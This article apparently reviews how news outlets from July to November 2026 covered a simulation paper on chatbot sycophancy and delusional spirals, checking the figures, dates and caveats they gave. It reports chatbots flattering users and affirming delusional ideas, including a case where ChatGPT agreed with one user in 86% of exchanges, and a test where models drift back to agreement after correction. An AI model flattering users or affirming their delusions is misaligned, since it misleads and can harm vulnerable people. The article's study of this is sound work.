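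快科技 correctly reported that a warning only lowers the risk. It also pointed out that in real life there is always more than one set of true facts, so a system that keeps presenting those on one side can persuade people that they have found the whole truth. The simulation, with its two headlines per round, makes this hard to see. In its headline, the site blames hallucinations, although according to the paper, eliminating them would not be enough.

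The article ends with a prompt that readers can paste into a chatbot to instruct it not to try to please them, to separate facts from inferences, and to give the strongest alternative explanation. The site warns that no prompt can guarantee reliable answers, and suggests resending this one whenever a conversation becomes too smooth and certain.

A small test in November suggests that it is sensible to correct a chatbot more than once. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had language models play chatbots talking with simulated users who voiced delusional ideas. He tried several ways of correcting the chatbots partway through, such as telling them at the fourth turn to be honest, or pointing out that their engagement had made the user more confident. The chatbots challenged the delusional ideas after each correction, but drifted back into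 agreement within a few turns once the user returned to the original subject.

### Old measurements of sycophancy

The paper's estimated sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% for leading chatbots is based on tests that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, so it describes models from that year or earlier. PPC Land gave the year but wrote that the team had "measured pi", the model's sycophancy rate, which makes a rough estimate sound like a precise measurement. CyberPeace wrote in the present tense that about 50–70% of responses from leading models show sycophantic tendencies in ambiguous situations, without telling readers that the figure was at least several months old.

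PPC Land also cited an analysis that Florida quotes in its lawsuit. In it, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT agreed with Allan Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. Because these figures come from one conversation that went badly in 2025, they do not describe a typical user's experience, let alone a chatbot from late 2026.

The Stanford study in Science doesn't fill the gap, because Cheng and colleagues also tested models from 2025. The large differences between products in the test that 404 Media covered in April are a good reason not to give a single range.

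張's article gives the most recent company figures. He reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced that its new ChatGPT models were much less inclined to agree excessively and better at recognizing risk in conversations about mental health. The company had worked with 170 mental health experts since the previous year and had recently consulted more than 80 licensed professionals on new evaluation standards. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the new model followed the safety policy 99% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4o.

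If those numbers are right, violations fell from 14% to 1%, a large improvement. But GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so part of the gap may have closed before 2026. The 99% figure also can't replace the 50–70% range, because the test measured whether the chatbot followed rules on self-harm. A chatbot could follow all of those rules and still tell a user that his mathematical theory will change physics.

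張 pointed out that the figure came from OpenAI's own test environment and might not hold for every real conversation. He also reported that Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, had judged the risk of ChatGPT's teen version "unacceptable". The August and September articles came out before OpenAI's announcement. Mafra published more than a month after it, and mentioned neither the announcement nor any measurement of chatbot sycophancy.

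Luthra's test used more recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. The models correctly criticized delusional claims when he presented them on their own, although they had affirmed the same claims in conversation. He favors the explanation that a chatbot's earlier agreement influences its later replies, but he hasn't tested it. He ran most of the interventions on a single model, so the result is only suggestive.

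If he is right, no single percentage will describe well how often a chatbot flatters. The simulated bot flatters at the same rate in every round and ignores everything said before the user's latest message. A real chatbot might give a sensible first answer and become steadily more agreeable over a long conversation, so a test of single replies would miss the problem. That pattern would also fit Brooks's experience with Gemini.

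Researchers are developing tests better suited to the problem. Several of the people who had studied the chat logs created *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures delusion-linked behavior in chatbots. A page of papers from Stanford on delusional spirals lists it, but none of the articles from July to November mentions it.

A lower sycophancy rate would change the size of the simulated danger much more than the paper's main conclusion. Even at a rate of 0.1, naive users suffer about four times as many catastrophic spirals as with an impartial bot. Warned users can detect heavy flattery more easily than mild flattery. None of the reports considered that lowering a chatbot's rate from 0.7 to 0.3 would make it much safer for naive users but might make it slightly more dangerous for warned ones, though their risk would stay very low.

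### Compared with April

The later reports were somewhat better than April's at describing the kind of research involved. All the later articles in the table at least call the work a model or a simulation. In April, Shahid said explicitly that the researchers did not test real users, but Blaze Media never mentioned a simulation.

| Report | Date in 2026 | Simulation or model mentioned | Result given in figures | User's trust in the bot explained | What it says about warnings |
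|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 快科技 | 28 July | Yes | No | No | They lower the risk |
| PPC Land | 26 August | Yes | Yes | Yes, briefly | They lower the risk a great deal |
| ThePrint | By 26 August | Yes | No | No | Nothing |
| Vazquez | 12 September | Yes | No | No | They help, but are about invented data |
| 張 | 13 October | Yes | Yes, wrongly | No | They don't fully protect |
| Mafra | 19 November | As a "formal model" | No | No | They help but don't remove the risk |

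Only PPC Land avoided the most serious omission in April's coverage by explaining that the naive user believes the chatbot is impartial. It did so in passing, while describing how the researchers modeled the informed user. The other outlets reported that even a perfectly rational person can fall into a spiral, but didn't mention this person's false belief about the chatbot.

Vazquez rightly noted that the conversations polarize, which most reports in both periods missed. Some move toward the truth and others toward the falsehood, depending on the user's initial opinion, so the bot does not push everyone toward a lie. But Vazquez also wrote that ChatGPT developed its arguments to deceive and manipulate Eugene Torres, which attributes to it a purpose that the simulated bot does not have.

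The newsletter Ninzaverse gave the strongest caveat. Its opening paragraphs say the study "mathematically proves" its point, but also that the researchers did not experiment on ChatGPT users or prove that anyone will become psychotic, and that the study offers a plausible pathway. The Decoder had reached much the same judgment in April, but put it in the last paragraph.

Ninzaverse's example fits the model less well. In it, a woman worries that her boss is about to fire her and keeps bringing the chatbot new evidence, which it accepts. In the simulation, the user contributes only her opinion and the bot supplies all the evidence. The newsletter's version is arguably closer to real life, where people tell chatbots about events that the chatbots can't independently check. But it leaves out the selection of news, which is how the simulated bot misleads the user.

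Several April reports had mixed the paper up with the Stanford study in Science, but 快科技's later article kept the two separate and cited each one. It also described a July preprint by three researchers from France and Italy, who asked more than 3,000 people six questions about details in films and let them decline to answer. Without AI, people declined or said they didn't know 35.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% when they could ask an AI for advice. Those with AI got fewer answers right (9.2% against 27.5%) but were more confident on average (75.9% against 29.6%). The site said it was unclear how much sycophancy had contributed to this result.

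It then linked all these findings in a sequence that began with ready-made answers, continued with flattery and ended with people losing the habit of checking. The sequence is plausible, but no study had followed the same people through all of it.

Later reports were little more accurate on the basic facts than earlier ones. ThePrint and Ninzaverse called the six-month-old paper new, whereas Mafra dated it to February. Vazquez credited the University of Michigan in his summary and the University of Washington in his text. He updated the Human Line Project's count of cases to about 376, while PPC Land, ThePrint and 張 repeated the older figure of almost 300. As in April, none of these reports included an interview with the paper's authors or an outside expert on the simulation.
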